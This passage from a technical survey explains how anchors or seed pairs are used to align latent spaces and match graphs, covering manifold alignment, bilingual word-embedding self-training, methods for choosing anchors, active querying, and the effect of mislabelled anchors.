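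### What the similarity has to ignore

Relative representations match only if the two spaces differ by a transformation that the chosen similarity ignores:

| Similarity | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|
| Dot product | Rotations and reflections |
| Euclidean distance | Rotations, reflections and shifts |
| Cosine | Rotations, reflections and rescaling |
| Cosine after centring | Rotations, reflections, rescaling and shifts |

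When a similarity measure ignores more differences, the representation loses any information they carried. Cosine similarity, for example, ignores a point's length, so the representation loses anything the length indicated, such as how strongly a feature is present.

CLIP and similar models place images and text in separate regions of a shared space, which makes it hard to rank a mixture of the two. Maystre and colleagues found that rotating one set onto the other improved search over such mixtures, and that then centring both sets to remove the shift between them improved it further.

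Stretching can be more damaging. In *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) tested four small language models on sentences generated from templates. They took each sentence's relative representation from one model and searched for the nearest match among those from another. With random anchors and cosine similarity, the nearest match was the right sentence less than 2 percent of the time in eleven of the twelve pairings, and 10 percent of the time in the other. Learned anchors and a similarity that also cancels stretching raised this to 82 to 96 percent, so the models held matching information that the standard method missed. Svendsen and colleagues warn that even this version may fail if the spaces differ by a strong nonlinear distortion.

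The anchors provide a quick test of whether two spaces differ only in ways that the similarity ignores. If they do, the similarities among the anchors must be the same in both spaces. In the two-dimensional example, the cosine similarity between *a*₁ and *a*₂ is 0.60 before and after the rotation, but the shift changes it to 0.26 and the stretch changes it to 0.83. Both problems can therefore be detected before mapping any new points. Agreement is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because two spaces can match at every anchor and still differ elsewhere.

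## Spread a few anchors over unlabelled data

Fitting a map to anchors alone can take thousands of pairs that someone has to supply. Unpaired data are usually much easier to collect. For example, biologists can measure gene activity in one batch of cells and proteins in another, but measuring a cell often destroys it, so few or no cells have both measurements.

Semi-supervised alignment anchors a few points and extends the correspondence to the rest using neighbourhood structure, meaning which points lie close together. If *x* is anchored to *y*, the neighbours of *x* probably belong near the neighbours of *y*.

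### One objective for neighbours and anchors

Manifold alignment assumes that both datasets lie on the same underlying curve or surface (the manifold), even if their measurements have nothing in common. It gives every point from either dataset a position in one shared space. Dernbach and Towsley (2020), in *Filtered Manifold Alignment*, write the objective as the sum of two terms. When the shared space is a line and point *i* has position *z*ᵢ, the loss is

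Σ *w*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ)² + μ Σ (*z*ₖ − *z*ₖ′)².

The first sum runs over pairs of points within the same dataset. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is their similarity, so separating close neighbours increases the sum. The second sum runs over the anchored pairs (*k*, *k*′), and μ sets how strongly it pulls them together.

Both terms have the same form, so an anchor is simply an extra link in a joint graph that contains both datasets. Let *W* be the matrix of all the weights, *D* the diagonal matrix of its row sums, and *L* = *D* − *W*, which is called the Laplacian. The loss is then *z*ᵀ*Lz*. Putting every point in the same place would reduce it to zero, so the method also requires *z*ᵀ*Dz* = 1 and solves

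*Lz* = λ*Dz*.

For each solution, λ equals the loss. The smallest λ is 0, and in that solution all the points coincide. The method discards it and uses the next few solutions as coordinates.

In *Graph Integration for Diffusion-Based Manifold Alignment*, Rhodes and Rustad (2024) credit Ham, Lee and Saul with this approach and with a simpler one, in which someone chooses the positions of the anchored points beforehand. The simpler version is easy to work out by hand.

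### Two chains

Take de Blanc's old corridor of four cells and new corridor of five, with links of equal weight between adjacent cells. Anchor the two left ends to each other at position 0 and the two right ends at position 1. An inner cell at *z*₂ contributes (*z*₂ − *z*₁)² + (*z*₂ − *z*₃)², which is smallest when *z*₂ is halfway between its neighbours. Every inner cell has to satisfy this, so each chain spaces itself evenly:

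| Position | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell | 1 | | 2 | | 3 | | 4 |
| New cell | 1 | 2 | | 3 | | 4 | 5 |

New cell 2 is closest to old cell 2, new cell 4 is closest to old cell 3, and the middle cell is equally far from both. De Blanc's search found almost exactly this map by comparing predictions, but this method used two anchors and no information about actions or sensors.

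If the anchored points can move, the result depends on μ, the weight of the anchor links. Anchoring two chains of equal length at both ends closes the joint graph into a ring. When μ equals the weight of the other links, two solutions have the same loss. One lays the chains side by side with counterparts together, and the other puts the chains on opposite sides of zero. A larger μ favours the first solution and a smaller μ the second. If only one end is anchored, the chains separate whatever the value of μ, so the method can need more anchors than the single one that is logically enough to match the chains.

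### Paths and random walks through anchors

Dernbach and Towsley illustrated the method with 400 noisy points from a rolled-up sheet and an S-shaped one. They linked each point to its five nearest neighbours, placed each dataset separately, and then used 40 known pairs to bring both onto one line. Placing the datasets first filters out noise within each one before the anchors connect them.

Rhodes and Rustad also join the two graphs at the anchors, but they measure distances between points in the joint graph. One of their methods, SPUD, uses the shortest path from a point in one dataset, through an anchor, to a point in the other. Their other method, MASH, uses the probabilities of a random walk that crosses between datasets at the anchors, which makes it less sensitive to a single misleading link.

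They tested SPUD and MASH on 29 public datasets, making two versions of each dataset either by dividing its features or by adding noise or a rotation. Between 5 and 50 percent of the points were anchors. SPUD did best on divided features at every percentage of anchors and improved only slightly as anchors were added. On the noisy and rotated versions, a simple form of MASH did best with 10 percent or more, but at 5 percent a method based on optimal transport did better.

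A good alignment may still do little to improve prediction. *Random Forest-Supervised Manifold Alignment* (Rhodes and Rustad, 2024) used 30 percent of the points as anchors, and many of the aligned representations gave less accurate classifiers than one of the original datasets alone.

### Superimposed but not aligned

An adversarial network such as CycleGAN can make one dataset's distribution match another's while pairing the wrong points. Amodio and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *MAGAN*, call this superimposing the datasets, as opposed to aligning them. Their network has much the same parts as CycleGAN, with *G*₁₂ and *G*₂₁ translating in opposite directions, plus a correspondence loss. For a known pair (*x*, *y*), it is

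‖*G*₁₂(*x*) − *y*‖² + ‖*G*₂₁(*y*) − *x*‖²,

averaged over the coordinates. It is zero for every unpaired point.

They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s, with the same images rotated by 120 degrees as the second dataset. Without the correspondence loss, the network matched 3s with rotated 3s in about half of 100 training runs and with rotated 7s in the rest. One labelled pair was enough to produce the right matching in every run, except for a few badly written 3s that looked more like 7s.

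The labelled pair constrains only one image. The other 3s followed, evidently because translating them all in the same way was easier to learn than making an exception for one. This depends on the network and the data, since a sufficiently flexible map could fit any finite number of anchors and still rearrange everything else. Rhodes and Rustad found that MAGAN's alignments got worse as they gave it more anchors, and they suspect it was overfitting the anchored pairs.

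A correspondence loss can use shared measurements instead of pairs. Amodio and Krishnaswamy had two batches of 75,000 cells from the same blood sample, with the same 34 proteins measured in each. The instrument had barely registered one protein in the first batch. A network without the correspondence loss corrected the difference between the batches but swapped naive and central memory T-cells. Penalising changes in the shared measurements kept each kind matched to its counterpart in the other batch. A biologist using the first network's output might have concluded that central memory cells had vanished or changed radically between runs.

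### Grow a dictionary from 25 words

Self-training turns the mapping's own output into new anchors, much as percolation matching does in graphs. Its best-known use is in translating word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words used in similar contexts close together. The procedure is:

1. Fit an orthogonal map to a small seed dictionary, using the Procrustes solution.
2. Map every source word and find its nearest neighbour in the target language.
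3. Treat these pairs as the new dictionary and fit the map again.
4. Repeat until the average similarity of the pairs stops improving.

In *Learning bilingual word embeddings with (almost) no bilingual data*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2017) rebuilt the whole dictionary of 200,000 words in each round. A more cautious version keeps only mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each word is the other's closest match. This leaves out many doubtful pairs, though early mistakes can still cause errors in later rounds.

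The accuracy on 1,500 test words was:

| English to | 5,000 seeds, one fit | 25 seeds, one fit | 25 seeds, self-training | Numerals as seeds, self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 39.3% | 0.07% | 37.3% | 39.4% |
| German | 41.9% | 0.13% | 39.6% | 40.3% |
| Finnish | 30.6% | 0.21% | 28.2% | 26.5% |

The numerals were strings such as "1992" that appear in both vocabularies, so nobody had to translate anything. About a third of the apparent errors were acceptable translations or other forms of the right word.

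The embeddings have 300 dimensions, and 25 pairs leave at least 275 of them free to rotate, so a single fit is nearly useless. For Italian, it got one test word right. But the loop can improve on a very poor start because each round never reduces the total similarity between source words and their nearest target words, and usually increases it. That total doesn't depend on the seed dictionary, which determines only where the search begins. Five different sets of 25 pairs gave an average accuracy of 38.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. From a random start, the search got stuck at a poor local optimum and scored zero.

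This suggested that a better search might not need seeds. By 2018, several adversarial methods worked without them, but Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018), in *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, showed that these often failed unless conditions were favourable, such as when the languages were closely related. Their own method begins by making a sorted list of each word's similarities to the other words in its language, then comparing these lists across the two languages. "Two" should have a list much like that of the German "zwei", because each is close to other numbers and far from most animals. Word pairs whose lists are mutual nearest neighbours become the seed dictionary.

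In *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?*, Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019) tested that method on all 210 ordered pairs of 15 languages, including Basque, Georgian, Korean and Thai. It scored zero or nearly zero on 87 of them in all five restarts. When they kept the rest of the procedure and supplied 500 or 1,000 translated words as seeds, it never failed and beat the unsupervised version on every pair, even between close relatives such as Swedish and Danish. The unsupervised method also failed completely when the two languages' embeddings came from texts on dissimilar subjects.

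The unsupervised start therefore often failed for distant languages, but seeded self-training still worked, though less accurately. Finnish scored about ten points below Italian and German even with 5,000 seeds. *A Survey Of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Models* (2017) attributes the unsupervised failures to differently shaped embedding spaces, and reports that words spelled identically in both languages often make better seeds. More seeds cannot make two differently shaped spaces match under a rotation. Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Offline Mapping*, attributed some of the mismatch to training the languages separately and proposed an alternative to mapping finished embeddings.

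### Hundreds of pairs, thousands of unpaired items

Images and text differ more than two languages do. In *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport*, Kordes and Dorent (2026) align an image model with a text model using 500 captioned photographs as anchors, along with thousands of photographs and captions with no known pairing. They give each item a relative representation based on the anchors, after correcting for anchors that point in similar directions. They then match the two collections fractionally, dividing a fixed weight for each photograph among the captions so that each caption receives a fixed total. Finally, they train two small networks on these matches, so that new items need neither the anchors nor another round of matching.

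The fixed totals matter because a few points in high-dimensional data, known as hubs, are the nearest neighbours of many others. Matching with fixed totals placed the correct match among the top ten in 80 percent of cases, compared with about 65 percent for choosing nearest neighbours independently using the same similarities.

They tested the trained networks on 400 held-out pairs from each dataset. The table shows how often the correct text was the closest to its image or molecule:

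| Method, with 500 anchors | Flickr30k photographs | MS-COCO photographs | ChEBI-20 molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors only | 22.1% | 14.6% | 16.1% |
| SUE | 7.8% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| SOTAlign | 35.6% | 30.5% | 20.3% |
| Kordes and Dorent | 36.6% | 29.1% | 22.1% |

The first and last rows use the same networks, so the difference between them comes from the unpaired data. *SOTAlign* (2026) fits a linear map to the pairs, then refines it with unpaired items, with similar success on photographs. Kordes and Dorent found that enlarging the unpaired pool from 100 items to 30,000 raised the top-ten score on Flickr30k from about 63 to 80 percent. Including each photograph's caption in the pool, without marking the match, made almost no difference. The benefit of the unpaired data shrank as they added anchors and had largely disappeared by about 8,000 anchors.

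Many manifold methods have to run again whenever new data arrive. *Guided Manifold Alignment with Geometry-Regularized Twin Autoencoders* (Rhodes, Rustad and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training one autoencoder per dataset to reproduce an existing alignment. One term in the loss penalises reconstruction error, another keeps each point near its place in the alignment, and a third keeps anchored points near their counterparts. Encoding a point with one autoencoder and decoding it with the other translates it between datasets.

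They didn't vary the number of anchors, but cite Rhodes and Rustad's finding that 10 percent is often enough. The anchor term quickly fell to almost zero, so the anchors had most of their effect in the original alignment. How well the autoencoders extended an alignment depended on the method that produced it. The distances between the positions they gave unseen points had a correlation of 0.80 with those from a full rerun of the joint-Laplacian method, but only 0.17 for a method that places each dataset separately and then rotates one onto the other.

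They also translated between two assessments for Alzheimer's disease, a set of clinical tests and a questionnaire about daily tasks. Predicted questionnaire answers had a typical error of 1.04 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Such predictions could indicate roughly how much help a patient needs, but they are too coarse to replace the questionnaire.

### Class labels instead of pairs

Sometimes nobody knows any exact pairs, but both datasets have labels such as "dog" or "fibroblast". *Forest-Guided Semantic Transport for Label-Supervised Manifold Alignment* (Aumon, Lizotte and colleagues, 2026) trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the labels within each dataset. Two points count as similar if they often end up in the same leaf of a tree. Each point then gets a profile of its similarity to every class, and the method matches points one to one across the datasets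 by comparing their profiles. It uses no anchors, so the amount of supervision is measured by the share of points with labels.

On lung cells, with 20 percent of the labels hidden, it tied for the best average rank among nine methods at merging batches while preserving biological differences. It remained strong with half of the labels hidden. Finding exact counterparts was harder. The last column below gives the score expected if every class matched perfectly but the order within it were random, assuming classes of equal size:

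| Datasets | Classes | Correct class | Points closer than the true match | With perfect classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and video | 28 | 40% | 9.3% | 1.8% |
| Photographs and depth images | 51 | 32% | 7.9% | 1.0% |
| Photographs and sketches | 125 | 14% | 11.4% | 0.4% |
| Two motion sensors | 6 | 63% | 17.5% | 8.3% |

Much of the error therefore comes from confusing classes, perhaps partly because Aumon and colleagues compressed everything into two dimensions for this test. But even perfect class labels wouldn't be enough to tell two similar dogs apart.

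### When the neighbourhoods differ

Extending a correspondence beyond the anchors works only if the datasets share neighbourhood structure there. Suppose one chain contains places 1 to 7 along a road, and another contains only places 1, 2, 3 and 7. With anchors at both ends, even spacing matches the second chain's place 2 to the first chain's place 3, and its place 3 to place 5. The anchors fit perfectly, but both other matches are wrong because places 3 and 7 are neighbours in the second chain but not in the first. An anchor at place 3 would correct both matches.

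Rhodes and Rustad saw something similar in measurements of three kinds of wheat seed, using 5 percent of the points as anchors. One kind had hardly any anchors, and its two versions drifted apart while the other two kinds aligned well.

The failure can also affect a whole dataset. SUE, one of the methods Kordes and Dorent tested, embeds each dataset using its own neighbour graph and uses the anchors only to align the embeddings. It did worse than training on the 500 anchors alone. Kordes and Dorent cite evidence that image and text models broadly agree on which items are close but not on how close they are. Adding a term that compared distances within each dataset never improved their own method, and methods without pairs did little better than chance.

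## Choose which pairs to anchor

In the road example, an extra anchor at place 2 instead of place 3 would have corrected only one of the two wrong matches, leaving the second chain's place 3 halfway between places 4 and 5. Either anchor takes one label, so it is better to decide where the anchors should go before asking anyone to supply them.

### What makes an anchor useful

When the ties come from symmetry, an anchor helps only if some surviving symmetry moves the anchored element, so anchoring the corridor's middle cell is useless. You can check whether a surviving symmetry moves an element before anyone labels it, because this depends only on one system's structure and on which of its elements already have anchors.

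An anchor should also add something the others lack, either a new direction in a latent space or a new way to tell unmatched vertices apart in a graph. *Spectral Clustering for Divide-and-Conquer Graph Matching* (2013) gives each unmatched vertex a string of bits recording which seeds it is adjacent to, then repeatedly adds the seed that most increases the entropy of these strings. A seed adjacent to half of the unmatched vertices can add up to one bit of entropy, one adjacent to 90 percent can add at most 0.47, and one with the same neighbours as an earlier seed adds nothing.

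Anchors should cover the region where the mapping will be used, because a map that fits well in one region can be wrong in another. The kind of wheat seed that had very few anchors drifted out of alignment for this reason.

Finally, the labeller must be able to judge the pair reliably, since a wrong answer can eliminate the intended mapping. Reliability depends partly on how the question is asked. Malmi, Gionis and Terzi (2016) argue in *Active Network Alignment* that people find it easier to pick the best match for a vertex from a list than to say whether two given vertices are the same, because a list lets them compare alternatives.

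Coverage and reliability often conflict, because people judge familiar cases best but the mapping may be needed for unfamiliar ones. Suppose the mapping is a straight line, *y* = *ax* + *b*. A labeller can give *y* at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 with a typical error of one unit, but we need the mapping at *x* = 4. The line through the two anchors predicts 4*y*₁ − 3*y*₀, which has a typical error of √(4² + 3²) = 5 units if the labelling errors are independent. It is better to ask about *x* = 4 directly, even if the labeller's typical error there is four units. But a doubtful answer is riskier when the labeller is choosing between a few tied mappings, because a mistake may rule out the correct mapping and leave only a wrong one.

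### Choose all the pairs in advance

Random sampling needs no computation, but it can miss small regions. If a cluster contains 1 percent of the data, 100 random anchors miss it 37 percent of the time.

Farthest-point sampling starts with any point and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen. It reaches the edges of the data, but it also selects outliers, which may be hard to label. K-means clustering divides the data into one cluster per anchor, and the point nearest each centre becomes the anchor. These points are more typical, but most of them lie in dense regions.

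Moschella and colleagues compared these methods on two sets of word embeddings, with 300 anchors, and on two image models, with 500. They also tried anchors from the most frequent words, after leaving out the first 400. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 if the correct counterpart is the nearest point, ½ if it is the second nearest, and so on:

| Anchors | Words, FastText to Word2Vec | Images, larger model to smaller |
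|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Farthest-point | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| K-means | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| From the 1,000 most frequent words | 0.84 | – |

Farthest-point sampling scored a third higher than random sampling on images, although Moschella and colleagues call the results comparable. On words, it gave a lower average cosine similarity between counterparts (0.81 against 0.86), so the best method depends partly on the measure. Frequent words made the worst anchors in this direction, even though people could probably translate them most reliably. In the other direction, they were almost as good as random words.

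Samples that cluster together in one network's space may not do so in another's. In *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization*, Hüttebräucker, Fiorellino and colleagues (2024) therefore cluster the data in one space and share the list of samples in each cluster, so that every network can compute its own anchors from the same samples. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) selects candidate anchors separately in each network, pools them and draws the final anchors from the pool.

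K-means consistently beat random sampling for choosing anchors in *Unpaired Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026), but the task was different. Its anchors are cluster centres that summarise the shape of each dataset, and the method still has to pair them up, so they don't supply known pairs.

In graphs, high-degree vertices are an obvious choice because each one gives evidence about many others. In *De-anonymizing scale-free social networks by percolation graph matching*, Chiasserini, Garetto and Leonardi (2014) proved that in networks of *n* vertices where a few have very many neighbours, about *n*^(½+ε) random seeds are enough to match most of the vertices that can be matched, where ε is any small positive number. Selecting the seeds by degree reduces this to *n*^ε. Their algorithm first matches a group of high-degree vertices, then uses them as seeds for vertices with about half that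 degree, and so on. *Vertex Nomination Via Seeded Graph Matching* (2017) points out that high-degree seeds would help less in networks that have strong communities and no hubs.

### Ask where the surviving mappings disagree

Active querying chooses each anchor after seeing the answers to earlier questions. Suppose two plans show the same building, which has 15 identical rooms in three rows of five, with doors between adjacent rooms. Nobody knows which way round the second plan is, or whether it is a mirror image. Four mappings survive:

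| Room in the first plan | Unchanged | Mirrored left to right | Mirrored top to bottom | Half-turn | Mappings left after an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left corner | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | 1 |
| Middle of top row | Top middle | Top middle | Bottom middle | Bottom middle | 2 |
| Middle of left side | Left middle | Right middle | Left middle | Right middle | 2 |
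| Centre | Centre | Centre | Centre | Centre | 4 |

The mappings differ most in where they send the corner room, so that is the room to ask about. If the labeller answers "bottom left", only the top-to-bottom mirror image fits, and it determines where the other 14 rooms go. Asking about a random room would have identified the mapping 8 times in 15.

This assumes the labeller is right. If the corners look alike and the labeller identifies them correctly only 70 percent of the time, it is better to ask about the middle of the top row and then the middle of the left side, provided the labeller knows these rooms well. If the labeller is 99 percent accurate on each, the two answers give the right mapping 98 percent of the time.

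Large networks have too many possible mappings to list, so Malmi and colleagues sample good ones. One version takes the 30 highest-scoring mappings, and another draws 3,000 at random, favouring high scores. For each vertex, they find the share of sampled mappings that match it to its most common partner, then ask about the vertex with the lowest share. In their example with five mappings, the shares for vertices A, B and C are 40, 80 and 60 percent, so they ask about A. The algorithm holds the answer fixed, aligns the networks again and repeats.

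They tested this on pairs of simulated networks with 1,000 vertices and about 30 candidate partners for each vertex. With one alignment program, 400 queries were enough to match the other 600 vertices correctly, whereas random querying needed at least 800. Querying the vertex whose current match had the lowest weight worked equally well here, but this simpler rule was less consistent on other data. Querying ten vertices at a time hardly reduced accuracy, although a batch can waste queries on vertices whose matches would determine one another.

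Querying the most central vertices usually did worse than querying random ones. Malmi and colleagues suggest that a central vertex's many neighbours already help to identify it. This doesn't contradict the result on high-degree seeds, because hubs help most when almost nothing has been matched, and these queries came after an initial alignment.

The simulated expert in these tests never made a mistake. Real experts may struggle with the same vertices that confuse the algorithm, which would reduce the benefit of active querying. Uncertain cases can also be unrepresentative. *The Battleship Approach to the Low Resource Entity Matching Problem* (2023) therefore combines uncertainty with a measure of how central a candidate pair is among similar pairs.

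### Learn anchors from mixtures of pairs

The procedures so far mostly select anchors from the available points. In May 2026, Svendsen and colleagues introduced PARAM, which learns anchors that are weighted averages of many paired points. Let the rows of *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the same *K* inputs as represented by two networks. The anchors are

*A*₁ = *PX*₁ and *A*₂ = *PX*₂,

where each row of *P* contains non-negative weights that add up to one. Both networks use the same *P*. Affine maps preserve such averages, so if the spaces differ by an affine map, each mixture in one space is the exact counterpart of the same mixture in the other. Averaging also reduces noise, by a factor of √*K* if the weights are equal and the errors independent. *ReLATE* (2026), by contrast, learns separate anchor vectors for images and text directly, using paired data to train them.

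The training objective for *P* rewards anchors that cover the data and point in different directions, and it controls their length. Unlike PARAM Single, the PARAM Multi version also trains the relative representations of each input to agree across networks.

Svendsen and colleagues also replace cosine similarity with the whitened inner product,

*s*(*x*, *a*) = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the network's points. If a second space contains the points *Bx* + *c*, with *B* invertible, its covariance is *B*Σ*B*ᵀ, and the similarity becomes

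(*x* − μ)ᵀ*B*ᵀ(*B*Σ*B*ᵀ)⁻¹*B*(*a* − μ) = *s*(*x*, *a*).

Rotations, stretching and shifts therefore all cancel, and the similarity keeps information about length. In practice, a slight adjustment to Σ makes the calculation stable but the cancellation only approximate.

For each test, they held one encoder out and learned *P* from the others. They trained a classifier on relative representations from one of those encoders, then applied it to the held-out encoder without further training. The held-out encoder still has to process the *K* inputs, because its anchors are mixtures of their representations. The image task sorted CIFAR-100 into 20 groups, and the text task sorted product reviews into two classes. With 300 anchors, the F1 scores, averaged here over classifiers trained on the other encoders, were:

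| Held-out encoder | Own classifier, ordinary coordinates | Random anchors, cosine | PARAM Single, whitened | PARAM Multi, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small (images) | 90.3 | 74.0 | 87.2 | 88.1 |
| RexNet (images) | 81.6 | 54.4 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| ViT-base (images) | 93.2 | 80.3 | 91.4 | 91.8 |
| ViT-ResNet50 (images) | 91.5 | 79.9 | 89.5 | 89.6 |
| German | 89.2 | 73.4 | 84.1 | 86.3 |
| English | 90.3 | 73.2 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
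| Spanish | 91.9 | 76.7 | 87.2 | 89.3 |
| French | 93.8 | 68.1 | 90.6 | 92.1 |
| Chinese | 88.4 | 80.2 | 84.3 | 86.5 |

These comparisons and the sentence-matching test on small language models change both the anchors and the similarity. To separate the two effects, Svendsen and colleagues tried all four combinations on images. With cosine similarity, learned anchors performed about as well as random ones. With random anchors, the whitened product made it easier to find the right counterpart but often reduced classification accuracy. The large gains in accuracy appeared only with both changes, so neither change alone explains the scores in the table. Random anchors near the mean may be the reason, because the whitened product gives them small, noisy coordinates that cosine similarity would rescale.

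The experiments don't show that anchors have to be learned, because Svendsen and colleagues didn't test k-means or farthest-point anchors with the whitened product, even though their coverage objective is a soft form of k-means. The method also uses many more pairs than anchors. Accuracy levelled off only when the mixtures drew on about 5,000 to 10,000 paired points, whereas 300 random anchors need 300 pairs. Extra pairs are easy to get when both networks can process the same inputs, but they would be expensive if people had to label each one.

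### When any correct seeds will do

In a large enough random graph, the choice of seeds may not matter. *Efficient random graph matching via degree profiles* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a method that first counts the shared seeds for each pair. The method treats a pair as plausible if its count is at least half of what a correct pair should have, and finds the one-to-one pairing with the most plausible pairs. It then counts again, using every vertex in this pairing as a seed.

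Let *q* be the probability of an edge in each graph and *s* the probability that an edge in one graph also appears in the other. If the number of seeds *m* is at least 96 log *n* / (*qs*), then with probability at least 1 − 5/*n* the method recovers the whole mapping from every correct set of *m* seeds, even a set an adversary chose after seeing both graphs. For any one set, the probability that the first pairing has too many errors is at most 2*n*^(−2*m*). There are at most *n*ᵐ possible sets, so the probability that this happens for at least one of them is at most 2*n*^(−*m*). The second count corrects the remaining errors.

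Ding and colleagues needed such a strong guarantee because they use the graphs' edges to find their own seeds. They look for high-degree vertices whose neighbours have similar degrees in both graphs, so a theorem that assumes seeds are chosen independently of the edges wouldn't apply.

The proof also requires *s* ≥ 30*q* and *n*(*qs*)² ≥ 6,144 (log *n*)². Even for identical graphs, both conditions can hold only if each graph has at least 2.6 billion vertices, with an average of about 87 million neighbours per vertex. The method may work on much smaller graphs, since the constants in such proofs are often larger than necessary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

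More importantly, the proof relies on every edge being equally likely and independent of the others, which spreads the edges from any large set of seeds fairly evenly over the remaining vertices. But in a clustered network, seeds in one cluster may have almost no edges to another. Similarly, in a latent space, anchors in one cluster may not determine how a flexible map should transform another.

Chiasserini, Garetto and Leonardi (2015) simulated percolation matching in *Impact of Clustering on the Performance of Network De-anonymization*, using networks of 10,000 vertices in which most connections were between nearby vertices. When clusters were very dense, the same number of correct seeds could match almost the whole network from one starting point and fail to spread from another. For example, an average of 2,000 matches meant that about one starting point in five led to an almost complete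 match.

Percolation needed far fewer seeds when they were grouped around one vertex than when they were spread evenly. It accepts a pair only when that pair is adjacent to several matched pairs, so grouped seeds can start the process. The matches then spread across the network, so this result need not contradict the advice about coverage. Dense clusters also cause errors, because their members share many neighbours, so wrong pairs can also be adjacent to several matched pairs. In one setting, about half of the matches were wrong.

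They found the same pattern in friendships among 133,573 users of Pokec, a Slovak social network. About 300 evenly spread seeds matched more than 100,000 users on average, but 17 percent of the matches were wrong. When the seeds were grouped, about a third as many were enough to match that many users, with the same error rate. Ignoring the edges from each user to their ten closest neighbours reduced the error rate to about 4 percent and required only slightly more seeds.

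## Detect and contain wrong anchors

Most of the results so far assume that every anchor is correct. In practice, people mislabel pairs, and iterative methods turn some of their own wrong matches into new seeds. The damage depends on how many anchors are wrong and how their errors are related. Independent errors pull a fit in different directions and largely cancel. Errors made early in an iterative method can cause more errors later. Systematic errors are consistent with one another, so they can support a wrong mapping in the same way that correct anchors support the intended one.

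### Two swapped labels

Suppose the intended mapping is the identity, and the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) in the plane are each anchored to themselves. If the labels of the first two are swapped, the anchors pair (1, 0) with (0, 1) and vice versa.

All four entries of *YX*ᵀ, the matrix that orthogonal Procrustes decomposes, are now 1. Its singular values are 2 and 0, and the zero means that the best fit is not unique. The identity and the reflection across *y* = *x* both have a total squared error of 4, and every other rotation or reflection has a larger error. The identity fits the two correct anchors exactly and misses the two swapped ones by √2 each, while the reflection does the reverse.

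Adding (1, 0) again with its correct label leaves the identity's error at 4 and raises the reflection's to 6, so the identity is the unique best fit. If the repeated point had the wrong label instead, the reflection would fit best by the same margin.

### Independent errors

Each anchor adds a term *yx*ᵀ to the Procrustes matrix. If the points are centred at zero and each wrong counterpart is a random point, the wrong anchors' terms average to zero. The sum of the correct anchors' terms grows in proportion to the number of anchors *N*, while the noise from the wrong ones grows only as √*N*.

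Suppose a share α of the *N* anchors is correct and the points vary equally in all *d* dimensions. When *N* is large, the fitted map misplaces a unit vector by a mean squared distance of about (1 − α)*d* / (2α²*N*). With 10,000 anchors in 768 dimensions, the error is 0.017 if a quarter of the anchors are wrong and 0.08 if half are. If three quarters are wrong, reducing the error to 0.08 takes 60,000 anchors.

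Real data are less forgiving. Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-way Representation Alignment*, rotated the latent spaces of ten image, text and speech models towards their common average. They shuffled some of the training pairs for five of the models, then measured how often the correct counterpart of a test item was the closest one. Their own method, GCPA, adds a small network that moves each item's representations closer to their average direction:

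| Training pairs shuffled | Rotations only | GCPA |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| 50% | 19.9% | 27.1% |
| 75% | 9.1% | 12.6% |
| 90% | 4.1% | 5.6% |

One likely reason for the steep decline is that latent spaces vary much more in some directions than in others, so noise overwhelms the directions with the least variation first. GCPA also depends on the average being meaningful, and Achara and colleagues found plain rotations safer when the spaces had too little in common.

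As a control, *Vision Wormhole* (2026) shuffled the anchors used to fit maps between two language models, Gemma and Qwen. From Gemma to Qwen, correct anchors gave an error of 0.23. Shuffled anchors gave 0.46, only slightly better than the 0.51 for a message about a different text.

### Graph seeds of which an unknown share is correct

*Graph Matching with Partially-Correct Seeds* (Yu, Xu and Lin, 2021) starts with a proposed partner for every vertex. An unknown share β of these seeds is correct, and the rest are random. The task is to correct all the errors using two copies of a hidden random parent graph. As before, *p* is the probability of an edge in the parent graph, and *s* is the probability that a copy keeps it.

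The one-hop algorithm counts the seeds shared by each candidate pair of vertices and matches pairs greedily, highest count first. The two-hop algorithm does the same with seeds exactly two steps away from both vertices. A wrong seed is about equally likely to support a correct pair and a wrong one, so it adds noise but no bias.

Two hops help in sparse graphs because many vertices have no correct seed next to them. Take the earlier network of 10,000 vertices with an average parent degree of 20 and *s* = 0.8, and suppose that 1,000 seeds are correct and 9,000 are wrong:

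| Average number of shared seeds | Correct pair | Wrong pair |
|---|---|---|
| One hop | 1.3 | 0.03 |
| Two hops | 22 | 6.6 |

With one hop, more than a quarter of correct pairs still share no seeds. With two hops, wrong pairs also share several seeds, but their seed counts typically vary by only 2.6, so most correct pairs stand out. In dense graphs this advantage disappears, because almost every vertex is within two hops of every other. The two-hop guarantee therefore requires *np*² to be at most 1/log *n*.

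For fixed *s* and large *n*, Yu and colleagues prove that these numbers of correct seeds, multiplied by constants, are enough to recover every vertex with probability at least 1 − 1/*n*:

| Algorithm | Correct seeds |
|---|---|
| One hop | The larger of (log *n*)/*p* and √(*n* log *n*) |
| Two hops | The largest of (log *n*)/(*np*²), √(*n* log *n*) and √(*n*³*p*³(1 − *s*) log *n*) |

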